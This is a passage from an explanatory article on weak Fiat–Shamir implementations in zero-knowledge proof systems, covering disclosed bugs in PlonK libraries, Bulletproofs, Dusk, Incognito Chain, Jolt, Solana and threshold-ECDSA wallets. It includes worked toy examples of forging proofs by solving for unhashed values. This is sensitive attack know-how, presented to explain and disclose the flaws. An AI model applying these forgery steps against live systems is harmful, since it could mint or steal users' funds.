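The forger knows v′ and γ, so it can open the commitment and use the coin like any other, but it can't choose v′. Changing t₁′ changes T₁, which changes x, so v′ is effectively a random number below the order of the group. For a 64-bit range and a 256-bit group, the chance that v′ falls inside the range is about one in 2¹⁹². Retrying lets the forger fix a few bits of v′, such as the last 20 in about a million attempts, but fixing all 256 this way is infeasible.

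The corrected recommendation includes V and the length n of the range in the first hash. Changing V then changes y, and through it z and x, so the equation the forger solved no longer applies.

### The same omission in PlonK

PlonK, a proof system from 2019, lets a prover show that it ran an agreed program correctly, possibly on private data. The program is written as an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications over a finite field. Some of the values in the circuit are public, usually including the output, and only the prover knows the rest.

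The prover encodes the left inputs, right inputs and outputs of all the gates as three polynomials and commits to them. It then commits to a fourth polynomial, z, to show that the wiring is consistent, meaning that a value leaving one gate is the same when it enters the next. If every gate and every wire is correct, a certain combination of these polynomials is zero at every point that represents a gate. The combination is then divisible by a known polynomial, Z_H, and the prover commits to the quotient, t.

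Only then does the prover receive a random point ζ, at which it has to reveal the values of its polynomials. The verifier checks that these values match the commitments and that they satisfy one equation, given here as in a talk by Dao, Grubbs and colleagues (2024), in *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems*:

PI(ζ) + Eq(ζ) + α·Per(ζ) + α²·(z(ζ) − 1)·L₁(ζ) = Z_H(ζ)·t(ζ)

Eq contains the gate conditions, and PI contains the public inputs. The terms with α, an earlier challenge, contain the wiring conditions. Checking the single point ζ is enough because two different polynomials of moderate degree agree at very few points, and a prover who has already committed can't expect ζ to be one of them.

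In the three faulty libraries, no challenge depended on the public inputs. Trail of Bits' *The Frozen Heart vulnerability in PlonK* explains how to exploit this in a version like the one in SnarkJS. Without running the program, the forger fills the gate polynomials and the quotient with random values and sets z to zero, which removes most of the wiring check. (SnarkJS accepted a zero polynomial. Against a library that rejects it, the forger has to choose the gate values more carefully.) The forger then hashes its commitments to get ζ and reveals the true values of its polynomials at that point. Every term of the equation except PI(ζ) is now fixed, so the forger can solve for T, the value PI(ζ) must have.

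All that remains is to find public inputs that produce T. If the public inputs are p₁, …, pₖ, then

p₁·L₁(ζ) + … + pₖ·Lₖ(ζ) = T

The factors Lᵢ(ζ) are known numbers that depend only on ζ and the position of the input, so this is one linear equation in k unknowns. The forger can choose all but one of the public inputs freely and solve for the last. For example, suppose we work modulo 11 with three public inputs, whose factors are 4, 10 and 9, and T is 6. A forger who wants p₁ = 7 and p₂ = 1 solves 28 + 10 + 9·p₃ ≡ 6 (mod 11) and gets p₃ = 5.

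With the public inputs in the hash, changing p₃ would change α and ζ, and with them the factors and T.

### Random and chosen false statements

In all these forgeries, the forger has to solve for part of the statement after seeing the challenges, so that part comes out random. The damage a forgery can do depends on whether the application accepts the random part and whether the forger can choose the rest.

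The seventh library, ZenGo's, implemented Girault's proof, a version of Schnorr's that works modulo a composite number N. Its hash left out the public key, so a forger who knows the prime factors of N can forge a proof for a random key, as shown earlier for Schnorr's proof. Trail of Bits' *The Frozen Heart vulnerability in Girault's proof of knowledge* points out that this may not matter for a standalone key, since anyone can honestly generate a random key together with its secret and a valid proof. The forgery is likely to be severe in a larger protocol that relies on the owner knowing the secret, such as joint signing by several parties.

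With a single Bulletproof, the forger also gets a random value, but almost every value is outside the range, so the statement is almost always false and the proof no longer enforces the range limit. Turning this into money is harder because a payment has to balance, and a coin with a random value will not balance against the others. Trail of Bits notes that Wagner's k-sum algorithm could solve this problem in Mimblewimble, a blockchain design built on confidential transactions. The algorithm picks one number from each of several long lists so that they add up to a given total, much faster than trying combinations one by one. A forger could generate many coins with random values and use the algorithm to find a set that balances.

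PlonK gives the forger far more control, since the forger can choose all but one of the public inputs. The attack can still fail if the remaining input has to be a date or a plausible sum of money, because its value will be a random element of a large field and will look wrong. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add the condition that at least one public input can take an arbitrary value and still pass the application's checks. They think this is very likely in practice, because a private payment system, for example, normally publishes a random-looking number with each payment to prevent double spending.

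The attack also requires the verifier to accept public inputs from the prover. If the two sides have agreed on all the inputs beforehand, the forger has no input left to solve for. SnarkJS's example code took the public inputs from the prover and passed them straight to the verifier, so a developer who copied it would not have had this protection.

### The 2023 survey

Two of the Trail of Bits researchers joined Quang Dao of Carnegie Mellon University and Paul Grubbs of the University of Michigan to find out how widespread the problem was. Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) surveyed open-source implementations of modern proof systems and found 36 that used the weak transform, affecting 12 systems. According to the slides of their later talk, they had examined more than 75 implementations, so slightly under half were weak. The survey covered code that the researchers could find and read, so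 it is a poor basis for estimating the rate in closed software. Maintainers have since patched some of the libraries, so the survey doesn't describe their present state.

A missing input in a hash doesn't automatically give an attacker a usable forgery, so Dao and colleagues developed new attacks on four of the systems and proved that the attacks work. The four were Bulletproofs, PlonK, Spartan (another proof system for general computations) and Benjamin Wesolowski's verifiable delay function, a calculation that takes a long time even on many computers at once but comes with a proof that anyone can check quickly.

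In their talk, Dao and colleagues summarized the method in four steps. The attacker identifies a public input that is missing from the hash, finds the verifier's checks that use it, computes a proof with an arbitrary witness, and then solves those checks for the missing input.

The attack on the delay function seems to have little practical use. According to lonerapier's *fiat shamir*, a set of personal notes on the paper, the forged statement would need an extremely large delay parameter, which makes the attack easy to detect. A false coin value is much harder to notice because the commitment containing it is designed to hide it.

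### A trillion coins on Dusk

The researchers also looked at applications built on the weak libraries, and in two blockchain systems they found a way to create unlimited money.

Dusk Network used PlonK to prove that its private payments were valid. The public inputs of each proof included the old and new coins and a nullifier for every old coin. A nullifier is a tag that marks a coin as spent without revealing which coin. An honest payer computes it by hashing a key and the coin's position in the list of all coins. The proof had to show that the nullifiers were correct, that the old coins were in the list, that all values fitted in 64 bits, and that the payment balanced.

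A forger could publish a new coin worth one trillion DUSK and name any earlier coin as its source. The forger could then build a PlonK proof from arbitrary polynomials and solve the linear equation for the nullifier. The nullifier was the only value the forger couldn't choose, but an honest nullifier is a hash output and looks random, so nobody could recognize the forged one as wrong.

Trail of Bits told Dusk about the flaw on March 18, 2022. Dusk launched a test network four days later and deployed a patch on April 11. No users' money was at risk, but Dao and colleagues do not know whether anyone carried out the attack, because a forged proof is indistinguishable from an honest one. *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* (Sheoran and Wik, 2026) reported a different flaw in the same library that again made it possible to create DUSK from nothing.

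### Incognito Chain

Incognito Chain had been a live network with real money on it since November 2019. Its payments hid the amounts and the identities of both parties. A ring signature showed that one member of a group had signed, without revealing which, and enforced the rule that inputs and outputs balance. Bulletproofs kept the values within 64 bits, but Incognito's code contained the error from the Bulletproofs paper.

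Incognito used the aggregate version of Bulletproofs, in which a single proof covers all the outputs of a payment. Trail of Bits' *A mistake in the bulletproofs paper could have led to the theft* explains that this makes the flaw much worse, because the forger can choose the values of coins instead of having to accept random ones. The reason is visible in the verifier's last check, which for three coins becomes

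g^t̂·h^τ = g^δ·V₁^(z²)·V₂^(z³)·V₃^(z⁴)·T₁^x·T₂^(x²)

This check depends on the three values only through the weighted sum z²·v₁ + z³·v₂ + z⁴·v₃. Without tampering with T₁ or T₂, a forger can make an honest proof for three small values, learn z, and replace the coins with others that have the same weighted sum. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security flaws in proof systems, describes in general terms how, under such partial hashing, a valid proof for one public input helps a cheater make an invalid proof for another.

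Suppose that a cheater in the small group has one coin worth 1, that values must lie between 0 and 3, and that there is no transaction fee. It makes an honest proof for outputs worth 1, 0 and 0. If the hash gives z = 2, the weights are 4, 8 and 16, the last of which is 5 modulo 11, so the weighted sum is 4. The cheater now decides that the first coin should be worth 2. The other two values have to satisfy two equations, one for the weighted sum and one for the balance:

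4·2 + 8·v₂ + 5·v₃ = 4

2 + v₂ + v₃ = 1

The solution modulo 11 is v₂ = 4 and v₃ = 6. The weighted sum is 70, which reduces to 4, so the old proof is valid for the new coins. The total is 12, which reduces to 1, so the payment balances. The cheater has doubled its money. The second and third coins are outside the permitted range, but nobody else can see their values, and the cheater can leave them unspent. In a real group those two values would be enormous, but the cheater could give the first coin any value, including one small enough to look normal if the cheater later had to reveal it.

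Trail of Bits estimated that an attacker could have stolen millions of dollars in this way without being detected or identified. Hiding amounts protects honest users, but it would also have concealed the new coins. As on Dusk, the forged proofs would have looked the same as real ones.

The researchers reported the flaw on April 25, 2023, a year after the Bulletproofs paper was corrected. Incognito's developers proposed a patch the next day and deployed it on May 1 as part of a new version of their privacy protocol. The first patch contained a bug that briefly took the network down. Once the validators had adopted the new version, all funds were secure as far as Trail of Bits knew. By then, the faulty check had been in use on the live network for about three and a half years.

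## Prover-supplied values left out of the hash

In the Frozen Heart bugs, the value missing from the hash was part of the statement. The prover also supplies other values in the proof, such as commitments, intermediate sums and the values of polynomials at random points, and leaving one of these out of the hash can be just as damaging. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026), a disclosure by a security company, gives a rule that covers both cases: if a value affects one of the verifier's equations, the prover and verifier must hash it before deriving the challenge that governs that equation.

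### One free value or two

Suppose that a verifier works modulo 101 and checks that

7v + 30 = 0

In a small example, the verifier accepts if 7v + 30 is divisible by 101, where the prover supplies v and the numbers 7 and 30 depend on a challenge. If the hash covers v, changing v also changes the other two numbers, so a cheating prover can pass only by luck. If the hash leaves out v, the prover can compute 7 and 30 first and then solve for v. Here v = 39 works, because 7·39 + 30 = 303 = 3·101.

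The prover has to accept 39, whether or not it is useful. But suppose there is a second unhashed value, u, and the check is

7v + 5u + 30 = 0

The prover can now choose v = 10. This leaves 5u = −100 ≡ 1 (mod 101), so u = 81. With only one free value, the prover would have to accept whatever result the equation gave, but a second free value lets the prover choose the result. More generally, each independent equation determines one unhashed value, and the prover can choose the rest.

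The forgery is then only as noticeable as the value of u. In the attack on Dusk, u was a nullifier, which looks random anyway. If u is internal to the proof, people have even less reason to look at it.

Leaving a value out of the hash does not give a forger anything to solve for if the prover can't change that value. OpenZeppelin (2023) audited a PlonK verifier for the Linea blockchain and found that several challenges did not depend on the commitments describing one type of gate. They were written into the verifier's code, so a forger could not adjust them. The auditors still recommended hashing these commitments, because the security analysis of PlonK assumes they are hashed.

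### Jolt

OtterSec found violations of the ordering rule in six proof systems between September and December 2025, and published its findings on March 3, 2026. One of the systems was Jolt, a zkVM built by the venture capital firm a16z. A zkVM proves that an ordinary program ran correctly, and Jolt does this for programs compiled for RISC-V processors.

Jolt relies heavily on the sumcheck protocol, which proves that a polynomial's values add up to a claimed total when each variable is set to 0 or 1. For example, f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y has the four values 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. A verifier could add four numbers directly, but a polynomial with 40 variables has about a trillion values. Sumcheck replaces the addition with one short message per variable and a single evaluation of the polynomial.

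1. The prover commits to f and claims that the total is C = 10.

2. The prover adds up the values over y only, which gives g₁(X) = f(X, 0) + f(X, 1) = 3 + 4X. The values g₁(0) = 3 and g₁(1) = 7 must add up to C. To save space, the prover sends only m₁ = 3, and the verifier computes the other value as C − 3.

3. The verifier sends a random challenge, r₁ = 5. The new claim is g₁(5) = 23.

4. The prover does the same for y. Now g₂(Y) = f(5, Y) = 11 + Y, so it sends m₂ = 11, and the verifier computes the other value as 23 − 11 = 12. With a second challenge, r₂ = 4, the claim becomes g₂(4) = 15.

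5. The prover shows, using its commitment, that f(5, 4) is 15. The two numbers match, so the verifier accepts.

Because the verifier fills in the missing half of every message from the previous claim, nothing can fail before the last step. Written out in full, the last claim is

r₁·r₂·C + r₂·(1 − 2r₁)·m₁ + (1 − 2r₂)·m₂

With the honest values, this is 200 − 108 − 77 = 15. The formula is linear in C, so if the challenges don't depend on C, a cheating prover can send false messages and solve for C at the end. Suppose it sends m₁ = 6 instead of 3, and the hashes again give 5 and 4. It needs 20·C − 216 − 77 = 15, which modulo 101 means 20·C = 5, so C = 76. The verifier then accepts the false claim that 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 76.

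Jolt runs many sumchecks together by multiplying each claimed total by a random coefficient and proving only the combined total. It read the claimed totals from a part of the proof file called the opening claims, but did not hash them when deriving the coefficients. Suppose two true totals are 10 and 20, the coefficients are 3 and 8, and arithmetic is modulo 101. The combined total is 3·10 + 8·20 = 190, which reduces to 89. A forger who wants the first total to be 11 solves 3·11 + 8·C₂ = 89 for the second total and gets C₂ = 7. The combined total has not changed, so the rest of the honest proof still passes. The theft of hidden coins on Incognito Chain would have worked in the same way.

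In the real system, the same claims appear at several stages of verification, so a forger has to change several of them together. Each check is linear in the claims, so the forger only needs to solve a small system of linear equations. To demonstrate the attack, OtterSec set up servers running vulnerable versions of Jolt and Nexus and invited readers to submit a proof that they had found a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. No counterexample exists, so any proof a server accepted was a forgery.

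OtterSec reported the flaw in September 2025. Jolt's developers fixed it on October 3, less than a week after the report.

### The other five systems

| System | Developer | Values left out of the hash | Equations to solve | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | a16z | opening claims | linear | Sept. 2025 | Oct. 3, 2025 |
| Nexus | Nexus | each component's claimed sum | linear | Oct. 2025 | Oct. 24, 2025 |
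| Cairo-M | Kakarot Labs | public data, including the output | not linear (unknowns in denominators) | Oct. 2025 | Oct. 31, 2025 |
| Ceno | Scroll | products and sums of records | one linear, one with a product of unknowns | Nov. 2025 | March 5, 2026 |
| Expander | Polyhedra | public inputs | linear | Nov. 2025 | Jan. 21, 2026 |
| Binius64 | Binius | public inputs and outputs | linear in the bits | Dec. 2025 | Dec. 29, 2025 |

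Nexus divides the checking of a program among components for instructions, memory, registers and so on. If the instruction component reads a value from memory, the memory component must have a matching record. To compare two lists of records, a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …, the verifier picks a random X and compares two sums of fractions:

1/(X − a₁) + 1/(X − a₂) + … = 1/(X − b₁) + 1/(X − b₂) + …

If the lists differ, the sums almost certainly differ too. Each component has a claimed sum for its own contribution, and these must add up to zero. The claimed sums also appear in a polynomial equation that the verifier checks at a random point. Both conditions are linear, and Nexus didn't hash the claimed sums, so a forger could run a program incorrectly and then choose sums that satisfied both.

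Cairo-M, an alternative proof system for programs written for the blockchain Starknet, uses similar fractions. It hashed too little of the public data, which includes the program's output, the final contents of the registers and a short hash of the final memory. These values appear in the denominators, so the equation is not linear, but a single unknown is still easy to find. For example, if 1/(20 − v) must equal 5 modulo 101, then 20 − v = 81 and v = 40. Several unknowns make the algebra harder, but OtterSec notes that general methods for solving polynomial equations, such as Gröbner bases, can still find them.

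Ceno compares records of what a program reads and writes by multiplying them instead of adding fractions. The prover supplies the products, and Ceno left them out of the hash. The forger then has two equations in two unknowns, one linear and one containing the product of the unknowns. Substituting the linear equation into the other gives a quadratic, which the forger can solve with the quadratic formula. Only about half of all quadratics over a finite field have a solution in that field, so the forger may need to change something else and try again.

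Expander and Binius64 prove statements about circuits, and both repeated the Frozen Heart mistake. Expander's verifier received the public inputs separately from the proof file and hashed only values from the file. A forger could therefore choose a false output, then solve a linear equation for public inputs that would make the verifier accept it. OtterSec claimed a $500,000 bounty for this bug, and the claim was still pending when OtterSec published.

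Binius64's code was organized around its transcript, but it too received the public input separately and did not hash it. Its verifier reduces the public input to a 128-bit number, each bit of which is a sum of input bits modulo 2. The input usually has hundreds of bits, so many different inputs produce the same number. With 512 bits, for example, at least 2³⁸⁴ inputs would produce the same number as the honest one, and the forger could substitute any of them.

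Four of the six teams released a fix within a week of the report. Expander's fix took up to three months. Ceno's took about four and came out two days after OtterSec's public disclosure. Each fix needed only one or two lines of code. OtterSec found the six broken systems after examining only a handful. It did not choose them at random, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but other systems were probably broken too.

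### Two bugs in Solana's confidential transfers

All six systems were relatively new. The same kind of mistake also occurred in Solana, a large public blockchain that offers optional confidential transfers for some tokens. The amounts are encrypted, and a program called ZK ElGamal Proof checks the accompanying proofs, such as a proof that the sender has enough money.

On April 16, 2025, a researcher using the name LonelySloth reported that this program, which had already been audited, left some components of a proof out of the hash. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*, an attacker could have used them to mint unlimited tokens or withdraw tokens from any account, but only for tokens with confidential transfers. Engineers started contacting the operators of Solana's validators privately the next day. Five hours later, they found a similar problem elsewhere in the code that needed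 a second patch. By the evening of April 18, operators holding a supermajority of the staked currency had installed both patches, and the developers announced the bug publicly.

Less than eight weeks later, on June 10, a researcher at zkSecurity reported another one, concerning the fee on a confidential transfer. A token's issuer can set the fee as a percentage of the amount, rounded up, with a cap. With a rate of 1% and a cap of 2, the fee is 1 on a transfer of 50 and 2 on a transfer of 300. Revealing whether the cap applies would give away something about the amount, so the sender proves that the encrypted fee is either the right percentage or exactly the cap, without showing which.

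Helios voters used the same kind of either-or proof to show that a ballot contained 0 or 1. The proof has two partial challenges that must add up to the hash c. In Solana's version, the prover sent k, the partial challenge for the cap, and the verifier computed the other as c − k.

The verifier then had three equations to check, one for the cap and two for the percentage. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the errors in the three equations, all of which are zero in an honest proof. To save time, the verifier hashed the transcript again to get a random number w and checked only the combination

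e₁ + w·e₂ + w²·e₃ = 0

If the errors are fixed before w and at least one of them isn't zero, at most two values of w satisfy this equation, so in a large field the shortcut is as good as checking all three equations. But the errors depend on k, and the hash that produced w left k out. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* explains that the omission is easy to miss because a challenge normally comes from the verifier and so doesn't need hashing. In an either-or proof, however, the prover chooses part of the challenge.

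Suppose that a forger sets a fee that is neither the percentage nor the cap, and that modulo 101 the errors are e₁ = 2k + 1, e₂ = 3k + 5 and e₃ = k + 4. The hash gives w = 10, so w² is 100, or −1. The combination becomes

(2k + 1) + 10·(3k + 5) − (k + 4) = 31k + 47

This is zero for k = 5. The three errors are then 11, 20 and 9, so all three equations are false, but the verifier accepts the proof.

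An attacker could have avoided the fee. As zkSecurity explains, the attacker could also have set a false fee that destroyed tokens in the recipient's account or created new ones for the authority that collects the fees. The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) on the June bug describes the danger more broadly, as unlimited minting or the draining of a victim's confidential balance. Unlike with the forged coins on Dusk, the recipient and the authority could have detected these forgeries, because both can decrypt the amount and the fee.

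The fix was a single line that added k to the hash. But this was the second such report, so the engineers decided not to rely on another patch. On June 11, they switched off confidential transfers in the token software, and on June 19 they disabled the proof program across the whole network. This had little effect on users, because the issuers of several large stablecoins had set up confidential transfers but not offered them to customers, and almost no money was moving through the feature.

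The program then went through two more reviews. An open competition, described in Code4rena's *Solana Foundation* (2025), ran from August 21 to September 23 and found no flaws of high or medium severity. Two consultants from zkSecurity reviewed the code for four weeks from mid-September and found no serious vulnerabilities. Solana Compass' *Confidential Transfers Return to Solana Mainnet After Year Long Security Pause* reports that the feature went live again on June 17, 2026, about a year after the shutdown.

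### The Last Challenge Attack

Solana's verifier used the number w only to combine several checks into one, and the prover did not have to respond to it. The last challenge in PlonK is of the same kind, and a mistake in computing it let a forger prove any statement, even a false one.

PlonK commits to its polynomials with a method called KZG. A setup procedure generates a secret number s, which everyone involved must then destroy. The commitment to a polynomial f is f(s), hidden in a group element the way a Schnorr public key hides its exponent. An operation called a pairing lets a verifier test whether one hidden number is s times another without learning any of the three numbers.

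To prove that f(z) = y, the prover uses the fact that f(X) − y is then divisible by X − z. It sends W, a commitment to the quotient. Let F stand for f(s) − y, which the verifier can compute in hidden form. The verifier checks that

F + z·W = s·W

PlonK needs values at two points, z₁ and z₂, so a proof contains W₁ and W₂. To avoid doing the expensive pairing check twice, the verifier multiplies the second equation by a random u and adds it to the first:

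F₁ + u·F₂ + z₁·W₁ + u·z₂·W₂ = s·(W₁ + u·W₂)

This is safe if the prover has fixed W₁ and W₂ before u exists. The blockchain verifier in gnark, a ConsenSys library that had also been among the Frozen Heart cases, computed u without W₁ and W₂. According to GitLab's *GMS-2023-3425* (2023), a copy of the official advisory, the verifier hashed only the first 32 bytes of its working memory.

To exploit this, a forger takes any honest proof and computes the two sides of the check. Call the right side s·A and the left side B, and suppose that A = 4 and B = 40. (The secret s is 10 here, but the forger doesn't know that and does not need to.) The forger then picks a false statement and fills in the rest of the proof almost arbitrarily, setting one value so that PlonK's main equation holds. This determines u, F₁ and F₂. If u = 2, F₁ + u·F₂ = 24, z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 5, the forger needs

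W₁ + 2·W₂ = 4

24 + 3·W₁ + 10·W₂ = 40

The solution is W₁ = 2 and W₂ = 1. The combined check has the same A and B as in the honest proof, so it passes. In the real system these numbers are hidden inside group elements, but the forger can still solve the equations, because this only requires adding the elements and multiplying them by known numbers.

This verifier's hash covered the public inputs, so the Frozen Heart attack would have failed. But the Last Challenge Attack gives a forger more control, including the choice of every public input. The forger cannot freely choose W₁ and W₂, but these values look random in honest proofs too.

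OpenZeppelin audited the verifier in August 2023 for Linea, a network that processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and posts proofs of the results to it. The auditors first listed the problem among several departures from the standard way of hashing, all of which they rated medium severity. While reviewing the fixes, they realized it allowed forgery and reclassified it as critical. A forger could have replaced the record of who owned what and stolen everything on the network. Linea had not yet released this verifier, and gnark's maintainers published a corrected version in October 2023.

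The official advisory describes how a third party could turn a valid proof into another valid proof for the same public inputs. *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, by Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, includes a working program that forges a proof for a public input of the prover's choice, so the advisory understates the damage. The researchers posted a short note on the flaw in March 2024, and the paper followed at a conference in 2026. They warn programmers not to assume that a challenge used only by the verifier needs less care.

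In a 2025 talk, *Exploiting Vulnerable Implementations of ZK-based Cryptographic Schemes Used in the Ethereum Ecosystem*, the same group (Ciobotaru, Peter and colleagues) described a related attack on FFLONK, a variant of PlonK. The faulty verifier hashed a list of polynomial values without checking its length, so a forger could derive the challenges from an empty list and solve for the values afterward.

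SnarkJS had a more basic flaw. Its PlonK code computed most challenges from the latest message alone. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, a forger could therefore work through the protocol in the wrong order. The forger first picked the quotient polynomial t, which determined the evaluation point ζ. Next it picked a wiring polynomial z that was zero at the points where the verifier would check it, which fixed α and removed the other wiring challenges from the equation. It chose the gate values last, so that the equation held for whatever public inputs it liked. The flaw was present from May 2021 to May 2023. Its developers patched the Frozen Heart bug in April 2022, so for another year the library hashed the public inputs but was still open to forgery. Nearly 5,400 projects on GitHub used SnarkJS.

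### Different transcripts with the same hash

A program that passes every value to the hash function can still break the ordering rule if its encoding is ambiguous, as sVote's was. After seeing the challenge, the prover can replace one list of numbers with another that has the same encoding.

In 2023, researchers from the company Verichains used this to extract private keys from cryptocurrency wallets. *New Key Extraction Attacks on Threshold ECDSA Implementations*, by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, describes the attacks, known together as TSSHOCK. They work against software that splits a signing key among several parties so that a thief has to compromise more than one of them. During setup, each party publishes a large composite number N and two further numbers, g and h, and proves that h is a power of g modulo N.

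The proof is similar to Schnorr's, but each challenge is a single bit. The prover sends a number αᵢ, receives a bit cᵢ, and answers with τᵢ. The verifier checks that g^τᵢ = αᵢ·h^cᵢ. A cheater can guess one bit correctly half the time, so the software repeats the proof at least 80 times and takes all the bits from one hash of N, g, h and the whole list of αs. To build the hash input, the software joined the numbers with a fixed marker, which the programmers of one library had labeled a "safety delimiter", but the bytes of a number can also contain that marker.

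The forger picks any τ and computes a = g^τ, which passes if the bit is 0, and b = a/h, which passes if the bit is 1. Since the forger can choose h, it can make the bytes of b consist of the bytes of a, the marker, and the bytes of a again. If a is written as 7 and the marker as $, then b is 7$7, and the lists (a, b) and (b, a) both become 7$7$7. The hash therefore depends on how many times b appears in the list but not on where.

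The forger guesses how many of the challenge bits will be 1, puts that many copies of b in the list, and computes the hash. If the guess was right, the forger moves each b to a position where the bit is 1 and each a to a position where the bit is 0. Rearranging the list does not change the bits, and the whole proof passes. With 80 repetitions, trying every possible count works about 64% of the time. If none works, the forger can usually start again with a new τ.

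A malicious party can use this forged proof to register values of N, g and h that make the other parties leak their secrets when they sign. One signature is enough to recover the entire private key. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists libraries maintained by Binance, Taurus and Thorchain among those affected, with potentially millions to billions of dollars in cryptocurrency at risk. The fix is to write each number's length in front of it, so that a string can be split in only one way.

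Many proof systems use hash functions that take in numbers in fixed-size blocks and fill up the last block with zeros. Singh (2026), in *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)*, found that leanMultisig, a zkVM from the leanEthereum project, did this without recording how many numbers there were. The public inputs (x₁, x₂, x₃) and (x₁, x₂, x₃, 0) therefore gave the same challenges, so a proof for one could pass as a proof for the other. The developers fixed this by hashing the number of inputs first, but only where the program hashes its public inputs. The underlying function still pads with zeros, so a programmer who uses it elsewhere could make the same mistake.

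One hashing component in Plonky3, a toolkit for building proof systems, had the same padding problem and two other flaws, according to the advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-46654* (2026). The component cut each 254-bit input number into 64-bit pieces and kept only three, so the top 62 bits had no effect on the challenges. It also lost information when converting its internal state into challenges, so different states could give the same ones. The advisory rates the severity as medium. Padding gives an attacker less freedom than the TSSHOCK marker did, because the two inputs can differ only in zeros at the end, but the discarded bits let an attacker exchange one hash value for another. Plonky3's maintainers fixed the component in versions 0.4.3 and 0.5.3.

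A second advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-3g92-f9ch-qjcm* (2026), covers a similar weakness in Plonky3's general hash function. The weakness matters only if an attacker can change how many numbers go into the hash, and most proof systems of this type fix that count in advance.

### Known thefts

There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen money by exploiting one of these Fiat–Shamir flaws. Solana's engineers found no sign of an attack through either bug, and Nguyen and colleagues know of no loss caused by SnarkJS. *Default Settings*, an article on the cryptocurrency-theft news site Rekt, reports no losses from OtterSec's six systems, most of which had no real money depending on them at the time. The lack of reported losses is stronger evidence that nobody attacked Solana, where some people could have seen a false fee, than that nobody attacked Dusk, where a forgery would have been unrecognizable.

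Two thefts in early 2026 exploited a different flaw in proof software. In February, somebody used made-up nullifiers to empty a pool of the privacy service Veil Cash in 29 withdrawals of 0.1 ether each, and later returned the money. A few days afterward, FoomCash lost $2.26 million in the same way. Both services used Groth16, a proof system whose verifier relies on two constants that must be independent. The developers had skipped the last command of the setup, which left both constants at the same default value, so anyone could forge a proof. Groth16 doesn't derive its challenges from a hash, so hashing more values would not have prevented either theft.

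## The attack on GKR: a circuit that computes its own challenge

To exploit a weak transform, a forger changes a value that the hash doesn't cover, so hashing that value stops the attack. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) shows how to prove a false statement even when the hash covers the circuit, the claimed output and every message from the prover. The attack targets a standard construction based on GKR, a protocol by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum that checks a large computation layer by layer. The false statement is about a circuit that contains the hash function's code and uses it to compute the challenge in its own proof.

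Cryptographers had known since the late 1990s that this kind of self-reference can defeat any hash function, but all the earlier examples were schemes designed to fail.

### Schemes designed to fail

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi asked in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998) whether any real hash function could replace a random oracle in every scheme. With a random oracle, nobody can find an input that has a rare, predetermined relation to its output, such as an input whose output is all zeros. They called this property correlation intractability and gave a short proof that no family of hash functions has it for every such relation.

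The proof runs a function on its own description. Suppose somebody picks a function at random from a large family and publishes its description, s, so that everyone can compute the function, f_s. Call an input x special if its hash equals f_x(x), the result of running the function that x describes on x itself. With a random oracle, any given input has a negligible chance of being special, because only one of perhaps 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs equals f_x(x). But if f_s replaces the oracle, the hash of s is f_s(s), so s is special.

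Canetti and colleagues used this to build a signature scheme that is secure with a random oracle but insecure with this function family. The signer first checks whether the message is special. If it is, the signer reveals the secret key, and otherwise it signs as usual. This is harmless in the random oracle model because nobody can find a special message. With the real function, s is a special message, so an attacker who asks for a signature on s receives the key.

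This scheme might still be secure with some other hash family. To get a scheme that fails with every hash function, they let the message specify the function. The signer reads part of the message as a program and compares the program's result with the actual hash. Running the program could take too long, so the message also includes a short proof of its result, which the signer can check quickly.

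Canetti and colleagues called these schemes "unnatural" and did not suggest that any published scheme had the same flaw. Their proof also applies only to hash functions whose descriptions are short enough to be used as their own inputs, so it doesn't cover functions with long descriptions that are used only on short inputs. But the examples showed that a scheme with a security proof in the random oracle model can still have a structural flaw, meaning one that no choice of hash function could repair. Many people had believed that such a proof ruled this out.

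Boaz Barak described an interactive protocol in 2001 that becomes unsound under the Fiat–Shamir transform with any hash function. The prover commits to a program, and the verifier replies with a long random string. The prover must then show that either its statement is true or the program outputs that string when given the commitment as input. The second option doesn't help a cheating prover in the interactive protocol, because it has to choose the program before the verifier draws the string. After the transform, the string is the hash of the commitment. A cheating prover can commit to the code of the hash function, which outputs that string, and so get a false statement accepted.

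Two years later, Goldwasser and Kalai, in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm*, showed the same kind of failure in the use Fiat and Shamir originally intended. They constructed a secure three-message identification scheme that produces insecure signatures with every hash function. This scheme was also a special construction, so the result did not threaten Schnorr signatures.

Strictly speaking, their scheme is an argument, not a proof. An interactive proof is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, while an argument allows convincing "proofs" of false statements to exist, provided that finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing power (Thaler, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, 2023). In *Why “Fiat-Shamir for Proofs” Lacks a Proof?*, Bitansky, Dachman-Soled and colleagues note that some hash function might still make the transform sound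 for all three-message proofs in the strict sense. Other researchers had conjectured that such a function exists, but Bitansky and colleagues showed that the usual method, which treats the attacker as a black box, cannot prove this from virtually any standard assumption.

Bartusek, Bronfman and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)security of Kilian-Based SNARGs*, studied a protocol much closer to systems in use. In this protocol, designed by Joe Kilian, the prover encodes its proof as a long, redundant string, commits to the string with a hash function, and then opens the few positions the verifier picks at random. Many fast non-interactive proofs apply the Fiat–Shamir transform to some version of this protocol.

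They found that the result can be unsound for any choice of Fiat–Shamir hash, but only if another component is contrived. In one version, that component is the hash function used for the commitment. In a simplified example, the verifier accepts if the first half of the committed string equals its random challenge. A prover in the interactive protocol would have to guess the challenge, but the contrived function lets a cheater find a string whose first half equals the challenge derived from that string's own commitment. The function still resists collisions, under strong but plausible assumptions. In their other version, the contrived component is the encoding, and the failure needs no unproven assumption.

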